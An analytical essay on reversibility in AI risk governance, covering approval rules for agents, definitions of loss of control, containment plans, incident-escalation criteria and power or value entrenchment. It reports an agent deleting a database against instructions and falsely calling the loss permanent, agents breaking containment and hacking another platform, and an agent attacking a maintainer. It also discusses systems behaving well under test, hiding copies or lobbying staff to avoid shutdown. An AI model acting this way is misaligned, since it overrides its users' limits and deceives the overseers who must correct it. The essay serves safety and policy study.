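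Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every impact at once should start with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to remedy. Suppose the delayed welfare payments will soon cause 200 families to lose their homes. The agency can prevent this by paying them today, but by next month other tenants may have moved in. These families should come first even though their losses so far are small. OpenAI's test has no equivalent rule for harms that are becoming harder to reverse.

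In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI. It is not legally binding and is meant to help governments carry out the council's treaty on AI. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of a possible impact. They look at reversibility separately before they judge the overall risk, so readers of a careful assessment can see whether the harm is permanent. Duration is not a separate variable, so a reversible harm that lasts ten years could look the same as one that lasts ten days.

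These methods help an agency decide which of its problems to tackle first, but they do not specify a level of irreversible harm at which it should stop using a system.

### Approval before an AI agent acts

AI agents, which carry out tasks using software and online services, need rules for single actions as well as for whole models. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a company cannot assess each one as it would a new model. One solution is to let the agent take reversible actions by itself and require a person's approval before irreversible ones. Reversibility then determines which actions need approval, but it does not change the limit on the model's overall risk.

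Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to consider whether an agent's actions are reversible when they assess its risks, and to set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. It recommends checkpoints for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments, and for other high-stakes actions. A reversible decision about a patient's treatment could therefore still need approval.

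Anthropic gives similar guidance in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave and which the company uses in training. Claude should consider how reversible a possible harm is, along with its probability, its severity and the number of people affected. During long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without constant approval, for example by making choices that people can easily undo. But it should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

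The cost of such a pause can be compared with its benefit. If p is the probability that an action is a mistake, q the probability that the reviewer notices, and L the loss that the reviewer would prevent, then approval is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

where c is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $3, one action in 200 is a mistake, and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. The results for three kinds of action would be:

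| Action | Loss from a mistake | Expected benefit of review | Ask for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files that staff can move back | $100 | $0.40 | No |
| Sending a routine message that nobody can recall | $20 | $0.08 | No |
| Deleting customer records for good | $50,000 | $200 | Yes |

Sending the message is irreversible but too trivial to justify a review. Requiring approval for every irreversible action would also make the reviews worse, because people who see hundreds of requests a day tend to approve them without reading them. If reviewers caught only 1% of mistakes, the benefit of checking the deletion would fall to $2.50, less than the review costs. Companies should therefore require approval for actions that are both irreversible and more than minor.

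The Replit case, in which an AI agent deleted a live database, shows how such a rule can fail. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. It still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent wrongly said this was impossible. Lemkin tried the restore function himself and recovered the records.

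Lemkin had in effect set an approval rule, but only as an instruction that the agent could ignore. A technical control, such as an account that cannot delete records until a person grants permission, would have been more reliable. Replit responded by separating developers' test databases from those that hold live data. The agent's false answer also suggests that companies should not rely on an agent to judge whether its own actions are reversible. In this case, the agent wrongly described a reversible loss as permanent. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly assumed there was a backup might delete the only copy without asking.

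A list of irreversible actions can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might delete an old backup to save space, which seems harmless while the original exists. A week later it might replace the original with a faulty version, which seems safe to anyone who thinks the backup still exists. Each step would pass a simple check, but together they destroy the data.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by making actions reversible. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days and holds large payments for an hour, people can correct many mistakes without having approved every step. This uses storage space and adds some delay, but it also protects against mistakes that a tired reviewer would have missed. Companies then need human approval mainly for actions that no delay or backup can make reversible, such as sending confidential records to a stranger.

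## Loss of control

Approval rules and backups protect people only while an AI system still obeys its operators. If it keeps running after they try to stop it, they have to regain control before they can repair much else. Researchers and governments call this loss of control, but disagree about whether the term covers every failure to steer an AI system or only failures that are difficult or impossible to recover from.

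### Three definitions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the full passage, which lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals. The code's description does not require recovery to be difficult.

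The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, is narrower. AI systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), changed the condition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Four invented cases show how the definitions differ if officials read them literally:

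| Case | EU code | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes, until staff cut its power | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers know how to remove a system's copies, but need two years and $300 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to stop a system until a researcher finds a cheap method a week later | Yes | Yes, for that week | No |
| Nobody can ever stop the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

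The 2025 wording depends on what people know during the incident, while the 2026 wording depends on how hard recovery is. Officials could apply the 2025 wording at once because they know whether they have a plan, but it might take them months to learn how hard recovery is. The 2026 wording also applies the same term to irreversible losses and to reversible ones that are hard enough to undo.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a program might copy itself between servers indefinitely but do no harm beyond wasting a little electricity. A regulator who knows that control is permanently lost still has to assess how much harm will follow.

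### Apollo Research's map of scenarios

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, examined what researchers mean by loss of control. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost. Of these 12, four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and mass manipulation.

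Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. They use persistence to mean how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system and by stopping the process it has set off, rather than how long the harm lasts or whether it can be reversed. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. If an agent deletes the only copy of an archive in one minute and its operator then switches it off, persistence is very low, even though the archive is permanently lost.

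To place a scenario on the graph, the team converted its estimated cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The 12 scenarios range in cost from $30 billion, which scores 71, to $550 trillion, which scores 100. Each tenfold rise in cost adds about seven points. The team found existing cost estimates for half of the scenarios and made its own rough calculations for the rest.

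Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to score both severity and persistence. They argue that events which take longer to stop tend to cost more, and cite studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. They accept that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for these 12 scenarios. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so the points form a diagonal line and the graph cannot show whether severe events are also hard to stop. A program that evaded removal for ten years but did only $2 million of damage would belong in the corner for low severity and high persistence, but this method would give it a score of about 43 on both axes.

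The team then divided loss of control into three degrees:

| Degree | Boundary | Scenarios plotted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Under $1.4 billion | 0 | OpenAI's Operator agent buys a product when the user asked it only to find the cheapest one |
| Bounded loss of control | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of systems that hospitals and ports need, until people take those systems offline |
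| Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe | 4 | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues would not count deviations as loss of control, though a literal reader of the EU code might. They point out that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Excluding deviations sensibly keeps everyday faults out of a rule about disasters and avoids false alarms, which could make officials sceptical of the whole subject.

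The lower boundary is less convincing. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation). But the same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A flood that caused $500 million in losses would therefore have counted as a national-level event, while an AI system that caused the same losses would only be classed as having "deviated" under the lower boundary.

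The scheme also doesn't clearly cover a permanent loss of control that people survive. Strict loss of control must be permanent and maximally severe, while bounded loss of control can by definition be contained. Neither definition would fit well if AI systems ran the economy permanently and kept people alive but powerless. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to price, so their count of 12 reflects which outcomes could be priced as well as which ones researchers worry about.

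### Costly and impossible recovery

A government could plan how to recover from a loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse, but if recovery is impossible, it can only act before the loss occurs. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his plan for such incidents on this difference.

Gruetzemacher wants governments to find the scenarios in which recovery would be impossible and make it possible, even if expensive. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their permission to run. Power companies could keep manual shutdown switches that nobody can override through a network. On this view, whether a loss of control is reversible depends partly on what people built beforehand.

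To contain a system that has already escaped, people would have to cut off what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes:

| Class | Measures | Harm the measures could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate the system, at most by disrupting one data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network | Severe shocks to supply chains if the disruption lasts for days |
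| 2 | Shut down power and other critical infrastructure | Disrupted medical, food and water supplies for billions of people |

Containment can therefore do irreversible harm of its own. If a government cuts the power to a region for a week, some patients who depend on machines will die, whether or not the AI system was dangerous. A shutdown is worth its cost only if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the shutdown prevents the loss, L is the size of that loss and C is the cost of the shutdown. With invented figures, a shutdown that costs $2 trillion and has a 10% chance of preventing the loss makes sense only if the loss would exceed $20 trillion.

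Gruetzemacher suggests that officials move to a higher class of containment when the damage to society exceeds a threshold roughly equal to the harm the containment would do. If they counted only damage that had already happened, they could wait too long, because a system might have done just $5 million of damage by the last day when anyone could still stop it. For his most drastic class, he compares the cost of the shutdown with the threat, which is the better test because it includes future harm.

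A successful shutdown does not necessarily end the incident. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials restore power and networks before removing the threat, they will be back where they started. He distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to control it. In an accident, such as automated trading systems reacting to one another in a spiral, disconnecting the systems usually ends the problem. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically for this reason. An adversarial system might hide dormant copies of itself or try to persuade staff to leave it running. The surest remedy would be to keep some of the containment in place indefinitely, even if the original damage was temporary.

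Gruetzemacher hopes that better preparation would make leaders more willing to act. A country with reserves of food and medicine could survive a long shutdown, so its government would have less reason to hesitate. Most of these proposals are untested, and he doesn't discuss how to detect an escape. But his plan shows that people would also do damage while reversing a loss of control, and this damage would not be included in an estimate that covers only what the AI system does.

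### Reversibility in four layers

People may regain control of a system and still be unable to undo what it did. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides reversibility into four layers. It applies these layers to the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year and has planted false stories in AI companies' training data.

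| Layer | Question | Time needed to judge | Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can anyone halt the process doing the harm? | Hours | Partly, because companies can block known sites but new ones appear |
| Control | Can the responsible party direct, change or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks | Not fully, because no single body controls every company's training |
| Technical state | Can engineers recover the earlier models and data? | Weeks to months | Only if companies across the industry retrain their models |
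| Societal state | Can society recover what it had, such as trust in information? | Possibly years | No clear way |

At each layer, assessors estimate the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Early in an incident, they use the highest share consistent with the first reports, then lower it as they learn more. For example, if an agent has read a hospital's patient records, assessors would treat the leak as irreversible until the logs show that the agent sent none of them elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues base this rule on option value, because officials who play down an incident too early may lose the chance to respond.

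Gomez and colleagues propose one of the few schemes for AI that make irreversibility a separate criterion. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight for deciding whether a national incident needs an international response. They rejected duration as a separate criterion because they thought severity and reversibility already covered it. Their reasoning holds for a long power cut, whose duration a good severity score would reflect, but not for a reversible harm that lasts for years because nobody pays to repair it.

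Irreversibility also has a limited role in the procedure. Assessors first ask whether an incident meets an immediate trigger, such as stolen model weights or a developer that cannot confirm it can shut a system down. They then consider whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe it is and whether it is spreading across borders. They consider irreversibility only if none of these has led them to escalate, and it counts only if the permanent damage has consequences in other countries. Excluding permanent losses whose effects stay within one country is reasonable for a scheme about international help but would leave a gap in a national one.

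Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. Irreversibility was one reason for escalating the disinformation cases, along with their pattern and their spread across borders. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often irreversibility would change a decision by itself.

One rule for assessing reversibility needs revising. If nobody can restore control of a system, assessors must treat the technical and societal damage as fully irreversible too, on the grounds that people have to control a system before they can repair what it did. Suppose engineers trap a rogue program on a few disconnected servers but may never be able to direct it again. The hospital it attacked can still restore its records from a backup, yet the rule would count those records as permanently lost.

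The EU code does not include irreversibility in its definition of loss of control, so a company that follows the code cannot assume that its loss-of-control assessment already covers reversibility. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the definition does include it. They also attribute the phrase "either extremely costly or impossible" to the code, although it comes from the 2026 report.

### Incidents in 2026

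The incidents of 2026 were far smaller than the scenarios on Apollo Research's graph, but they show how quickly people regained control and what they could restore afterwards.

On August 18, after its agents hacked the platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

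Both incidents fit a literal reading of the EU code, because for a time OpenAI could not reliably direct its systems. Neither fits the 2026 report's definition unless a pause of about two weeks counts as extremely costly. In terms of the four layers, OpenAI contained the systems and restored control. But the length of the pauses shows how long the company took to respond, not how long any harm lasted. Pausing an agent, for however long, does not delete private data it has already copied from someone else's computers.

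OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Whether this is fast enough depends on the harm. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries ten gigabits a second. Copying the weights would take 800 seconds, so a halt order given at the start would stop the transfer at about 4%. An agent that needed one second to send a confidential letter would finish well before the halt took effect.

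The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody gives the order, so a fast halt does little to limit harm that nobody has noticed. If monitors took four hours to notice a problem and managers took 20 minutes to decide, the halt would account for about 0.2% of the delay. In the SolarWinds cyberattack, which Gomez and colleagues use as a comparison, the attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone discovered them, and their compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations.

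Of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested, four date from early 2026, and two of those involved AI agents. In January, security researchers found that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like digital keys. A company can cancel and replace a token, but it cannot take back a leaked email address, so the two losses need separate ratings.

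In February, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues rated the incident as an alert. One of their triggers for immediate escalation is that no developer has confirmed it can shut the agent down. Read strictly, that trigger was met, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. An alert was still the more sensible rating, since damage to one man's reputation does not warrant an international emergency meeting. The case shows that a rule about control also needs a minimum level of harm.

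### The argument for a stricter limit

The argument for tolerating less probability of an irreversible loss of control than of a recoverable one has three premises:

1. People get no second attempt. They cannot use what they learn from the failure to prevent the next one.
2. They cannot correct the outcome later, because correcting it would require the control they have lost.
3. The system may resist repair, which a flood or a chemical spill does not.

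The first premise rules out learning from early cases, which is how doctors came to protect later natalizumab patients. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control within 50 years is about 39%. If people could recover from the first one, they could lower the risk for the remaining years.

Supporters of ordinary limits can reply that smaller, recoverable incidents will probably come first. OpenAI did change its training after September's incident, and Stix and colleagues suggest that some minor deviations could serve as early warnings. This reply weakens the premise but does not refute it, because lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A capable system could behave well in every test and small trial but behave differently once it had the means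 to escape permanently.

The second and third premises affect the size of the expected harm. Let p be the yearly probability that a system escapes, h the damage before people regain control, r the probability that they do regain it, and L the further loss if they never do. Then

expected harm = p × [h + (1 − r) × L]

Suppose that a regulator accepts an expected harm of $10 million a year, the first phase of an escape does $1 billion of damage, and a permanent loss of control would cost a further $1 trillion. The highest acceptable probability of an escape depends heavily on r:

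| Chance of regaining control | Highest acceptable probability of an escape per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 90% | About 1 in 10,100 |
| 50% | About 1 in 50,100 |

A 1% chance of not recovering makes the limit eleven times stricter, even though the first phase of the incident is identical. An opponent that resists repair lowers r, which lowers the acceptable probability further, so experience with natural disasters may be a poor guide. Engineers who have restored power after many hurricanes can be confident of doing so again, but that confidence may not carry over to an opponent that responds to their plans.

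The third premise applies only to a capable system whose goals conflict with those of its operators. It does not cover accidents caused by badly designed programs interacting, or gradual dependence on AI, in which people might stop wanting to regain control. A regulator who cited resistance to justify a stricter limit would therefore have to explain why a particular system might resist. The first two premises do not depend on the system's goals, so they still support a stricter limit for accidents from which nobody could recover.

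### Whether irreversibility would count twice

Critics can object that the definition of loss of control already includes irreversibility. Under the 2026 report's wording, every loss of control is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. A government that sets a strict limit for that reason and then adds a penalty for irreversibility penalises the same feature twice.

The objection is sound in that case, but the 2026 wording only defines what counts as loss of control. It doesn't limit how much of that risk a company may accept. A company could adopt the definition and still apply the limit it uses for a temporary cyberattack with the same estimated damage, so irreversibility would change only how the risk is classified.

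The definition also groups together losses of control that differ in reversibility. One that costs $300 billion to reverse and one that nobody can reverse both qualify, but people can try again only after the first. The objection hardly applies to the EU code, which can count a loss of control that people reverse in ten minutes.

Here too, the formula above already includes the loss that follows if people never regain control, so an extra factor for permanence would count that loss twice. An additional margin would have to be justified by something the formula leaves out, such as option value.

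Regulators can more easily avoid both forms of double counting if they define loss of control without reference to recovery, as the EU code does, and estimate the likelihood of recovery separately. Readers can then see where irreversibility enters the calculation. But this definition will include many minor faults, so the rule would need a minimum severity to exclude them.

### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain

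A stricter limit on probability is of little use if nobody can estimate the probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also finds that it is difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified.

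Part of the difficulty is that loss of control requires three conditions together, according to the report: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them against human control, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of each condition, given the ones before it, at 2%, and another puts it at 40%. Multiplying the three gives 0.0008% for the first analyst and 6.4% for the second, which is 8,000 times as high. If a regulator tightened the limit from 0.1% to 0.01%, the first analyst would still find the system acceptable and the second would still reject it.

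This is a serious problem for any numerical limit, but it is not a reason to prefer a looser one. A regulator who thought the two analysts equally likely to be right would use their average, about 3.2%, which exceeds both limits. Even if the regulator gave the second analyst only a 1% chance of being right, the weighted probability would be about 0.065%. That is within the looser limit but exceeds the stricter one, so the choice of limit can still matter. Weighting the estimates this way also means that one alarming estimate could decide the result, which developers would reasonably resent.

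The facts can also change quickly. In February 2026, the report judged that AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control and that agents still consistently failed on longer tasks. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked another company. An estimate from February would already have needed revision, even though this was not loss of control as the report defines it.

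Regulators could rely less on the probability of an escape and more on the probability of recovery, which developers can partly test. A developer can measure how long its staff take to notice and halt a simulated escape, check whether it can account for every copy of a model, and rebuild a damaged system from backups. If it fails these tests, the regulator has evidence that recovery is doubtful, whatever experts believe about the system's goals. Passing is weaker evidence that recovery would succeed, because the drills test staff and equipment but not how a system would behave if it tried to avoid being stopped.

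## Entrenchment of power, values and dependence

Entrenchment means that a distribution of power, a set of values or a dependence on AI has become very hard to change. This could happen even if people kept control of every AI system. For example, if a dictator's AI systems always obey him, his subjects may never be able to remove him.

### What becomes hard to change

| Entrenchment of | Why change gets harder | When correction becomes unlikely |
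|---|---|---|
| A ruling group | Rulers weaken the courts, rivals and voters who could remove them | Rulers no longer need anyone who could refuse to cooperate |
| Values | People who hold the values decide what others learn, so alternatives lose supporters | Nobody with influence holds an alternative or is likely to adopt one |
| Dependence on AI | Workers lose skills, and organisations scrap older equipment and procedures | Nobody can do the work without AI, or society could not cope while people relearned it |

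Dependence can build up without anyone choosing it, as when hospitals hand over diagnosis to AI until nobody is left to teach new doctors. A tax office that replaced its assessors with an AI system could also end up with nobody to train new ones. Even if the government could still train new assessors, it would have to raise money without them for several years.

Researchers often call entrenchment "lock-in". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks defining lock-in as a situation nobody can leave would miss an important case, in which rulers could give up power but never choose to. Similarly, a government might be able to clean up an abandoned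 mine but never do it.

Entrenchment is not always harmful. Many constitutions deliberately make free elections hard to abolish. A regulator therefore has to explain why a particular case is harmful, and the least partisan explanation is that people can no longer correct their mistakes. Losing that ability should worry even people who like the present rulers or values, unless they are certain they are right.

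### Seizing power with AI

Rulers have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation is otherwise needed to seize and keep power. A head of state could order military AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Insiders at a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup and hack its opponents. Whoever took power could then use the same systems to watch the population and put down revolts.

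The strongest objection is that machines would first have to replace people in many jobs, and people would notice. Armies buy equipment over years, and a legislature could require military AI to refuse illegal orders. Rival politicians and other countries would also have AI. This objection is good against open loyalty but weaker against secret loyalties, because officials might believe they had bought a system that obeys the law.

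The chance that a group seizes power is also different from the chance that it keeps it. If the chance of an AI-enabled coup within ten years were 2%, and one in ten of the resulting regimes would last more than a century, the chance of a coup in that period leading to more than a century of rule would be 0.2%. An assessor who estimated only the chance of a coup would not distinguish a junta that fell within a week from one that nobody could remove.

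Power could also become concentrated without a coup. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). In this scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break.

### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

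Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this limit. Forethought's essay summarises how a government that dominated the world could try to make its constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example through police and military robots that obey the constitution.
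3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads an original copy to check that later versions still have the same goals.

The last step is the most open to objection. The original copy would have to judge situations that its makers never imagined. The institution might fail as the world changed if the copy applied the old rules rigidly, but learning about the new world first might shift the copy's goals, since an AI system's values may not be stored in a separate part that engineers can freeze. Developers also cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they want. Copying could plausibly preserve a constitution's text and its first interpreter for a very long time, but it is less clear that they could keep governing well enough to stay in power.

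MacAskill looks more broadly at effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change its expected value. He calls this "persistent path-dependence". Possible causes include AI-run institutions, rulers who never die, new beings whose makers choose their values, and a single country or alliance with no serious rivals. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He gives this figure as his own judgement, without deriving it.

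The obvious objection is that many rulers and moral codes have seemed permanent to the people living under them and then ended. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the leader of East Germany, said that the Berlin Wall could still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. It opened that November. Slavery was legal in much of the world for most of recorded history and is now illegal almost everywhere.

MacAskill replies that the causes of such upheavals could end. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced new inventions, revolts and invasions. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that constant change can stop, but it is not evidence that political change will stop.

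History also contains permanent losses. MacAskill describes the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. No ruler had to stay in power for this loss to be permanent, so the fall of many regimes is better evidence against permanent rule than against the permanent destruction of a minority's way of life.

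The dispute over permanent rule is about whether a regime's risk of falling stays constant. If a regime has a steady 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1%. MacAskill suggests that the risk might shrink instead. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

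Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage, and this chance halves at each later stage. Its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. If the chance of losing power stays at 10% per stage, the government will eventually lose power, though it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which is more than 10,000 years. The argument for permanence therefore depends on the risk falling quickly enough, and nobody has observed a regime for long enough to show that the risk can fall that quickly.

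If MacAskill is right, the government's hold on power could become irreversible in the first ten years, while it still looks temporary.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need people to spread them, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions would have less reason to respond.

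Oil states are a partial precedent. A government that relies on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be similarly tempted to ignore its citizens. It might also have automated police that, unlike human officers, would never refuse an order.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people will regain some economic security. But the government will also have more leverage over them, because they will rely on it for money and it will no longer need their taxes.

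Prosperity could hide people's loss of control over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In their simplified illustration, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A government that used wages as its warning sign would see them rise until shortly before the collapse.

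The strongest objection comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out conflict, political movements and changes in how people understand AI, any of which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. He adds that people may react to the expectation of advanced AI before it arrives.

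Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this is too simple, since the threat to jobs that enriches companies could also unite voters against them. But workers who strike and soldiers who refuse orders have power because others need them. His objection is therefore most convincing while institutions still depend on people and less so once AI has replaced them, which makes the timing of resistance important. Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of where any tipping point lies to further research.

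### Keeping duration apart from size

A slow loss of influence may do little harm in any one year and a great deal over a century. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to record both facts. They divide the value or harm that a decision adds through some feature of the world into three factors:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
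- contingency = ΔT / T

T is how long the feature lasts after the decision, ΔT is how much of that time the decision added, and ΔV is the value the decision added. Significance is the average value per unit of added time (ΔV/ΔT), and contingency is the share of the duration due to the decision (ΔT/T). Multiplying significance, contingency and T gives ΔV.

In their example, a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would exist only in the second and third periods without the decision, but exists in all four with it. The decision adds the first and fourth periods, which are worth 1 + 8 = 9 in total. Significance is 9/2, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2, and their product is also 9.

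The same method can compare two invented political harms, measured in arbitrary units:

| Decision | Harm per year | Duration | Share due to the decision | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harsh curfew | 60 | 1 year | 100% | 60 |
| A law that lets the president choose every judge | 2 | 40 years | 75% | 60 |

The share for the law is 75% because, without this decision, parliament would have passed the same law 30 years later. A threshold based on the worst moment would rate the curfew 30 times as severe as the law, while one based on total harm would rate them equally. The framework gives officials both comparisons without adding a penalty for duration.

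How long a law lasts does not show whether it is reversible. A law might last 40 years because nobody can repeal it or because nobody tries. Contingency does not establish reversibility either, since it concerns what would have happened if the law had not been passed, not whether people could repeal it afterwards.

Averages can also mislead when the duration is uncertain. If a law has a 99% chance of lasting 10 years and a 1% chance of lasting 10,000, its expected duration is about 110 years, which is close to neither outcome. MacAskill and colleagues describe an alternative version with probability as a fourth factor, so an assessor could enter the 1% and the 10,000 years separately. This version suits risk thresholds better because probability is already a separate quantity in them.

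They also warn against multiplying separate averages. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be harsh and short, doing 10 units of harm a year for 2 years, or mild and long, doing 1 unit a year for 20 years. The total harm is 20 units either way, but multiplying the average harm per year by the average duration gives 5.5 × 11, or 60.5. They present the framework as a useful guide and accept that other versions may suit some decisions better.

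### Feedback between models and beliefs

Researchers have begun to study how values become entrenched. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users. In their account, users become more confident because they mistake their own views for independent evidence, and new models then learn from those users.

In their mathematical model, users who each have some evidence about a fact also consult one AI model. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

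(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI model's belief. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.21, and the group settles on a false belief. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the group finds the truth.

The false belief is permanent only if users' trust in the model stays high. If they became suspicious and λ₂ fell from 0.11 to 0.08, the product would drop to 0.88 and, under the same equations, new evidence would gradually bring the group back to the truth.

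Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people and an authority that summarised their views. On four disputed questions, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from the outside world that might have changed their minds.

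Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. The team measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. It fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change at that point would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could study. A separate analysis of the heaviest users found changes in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

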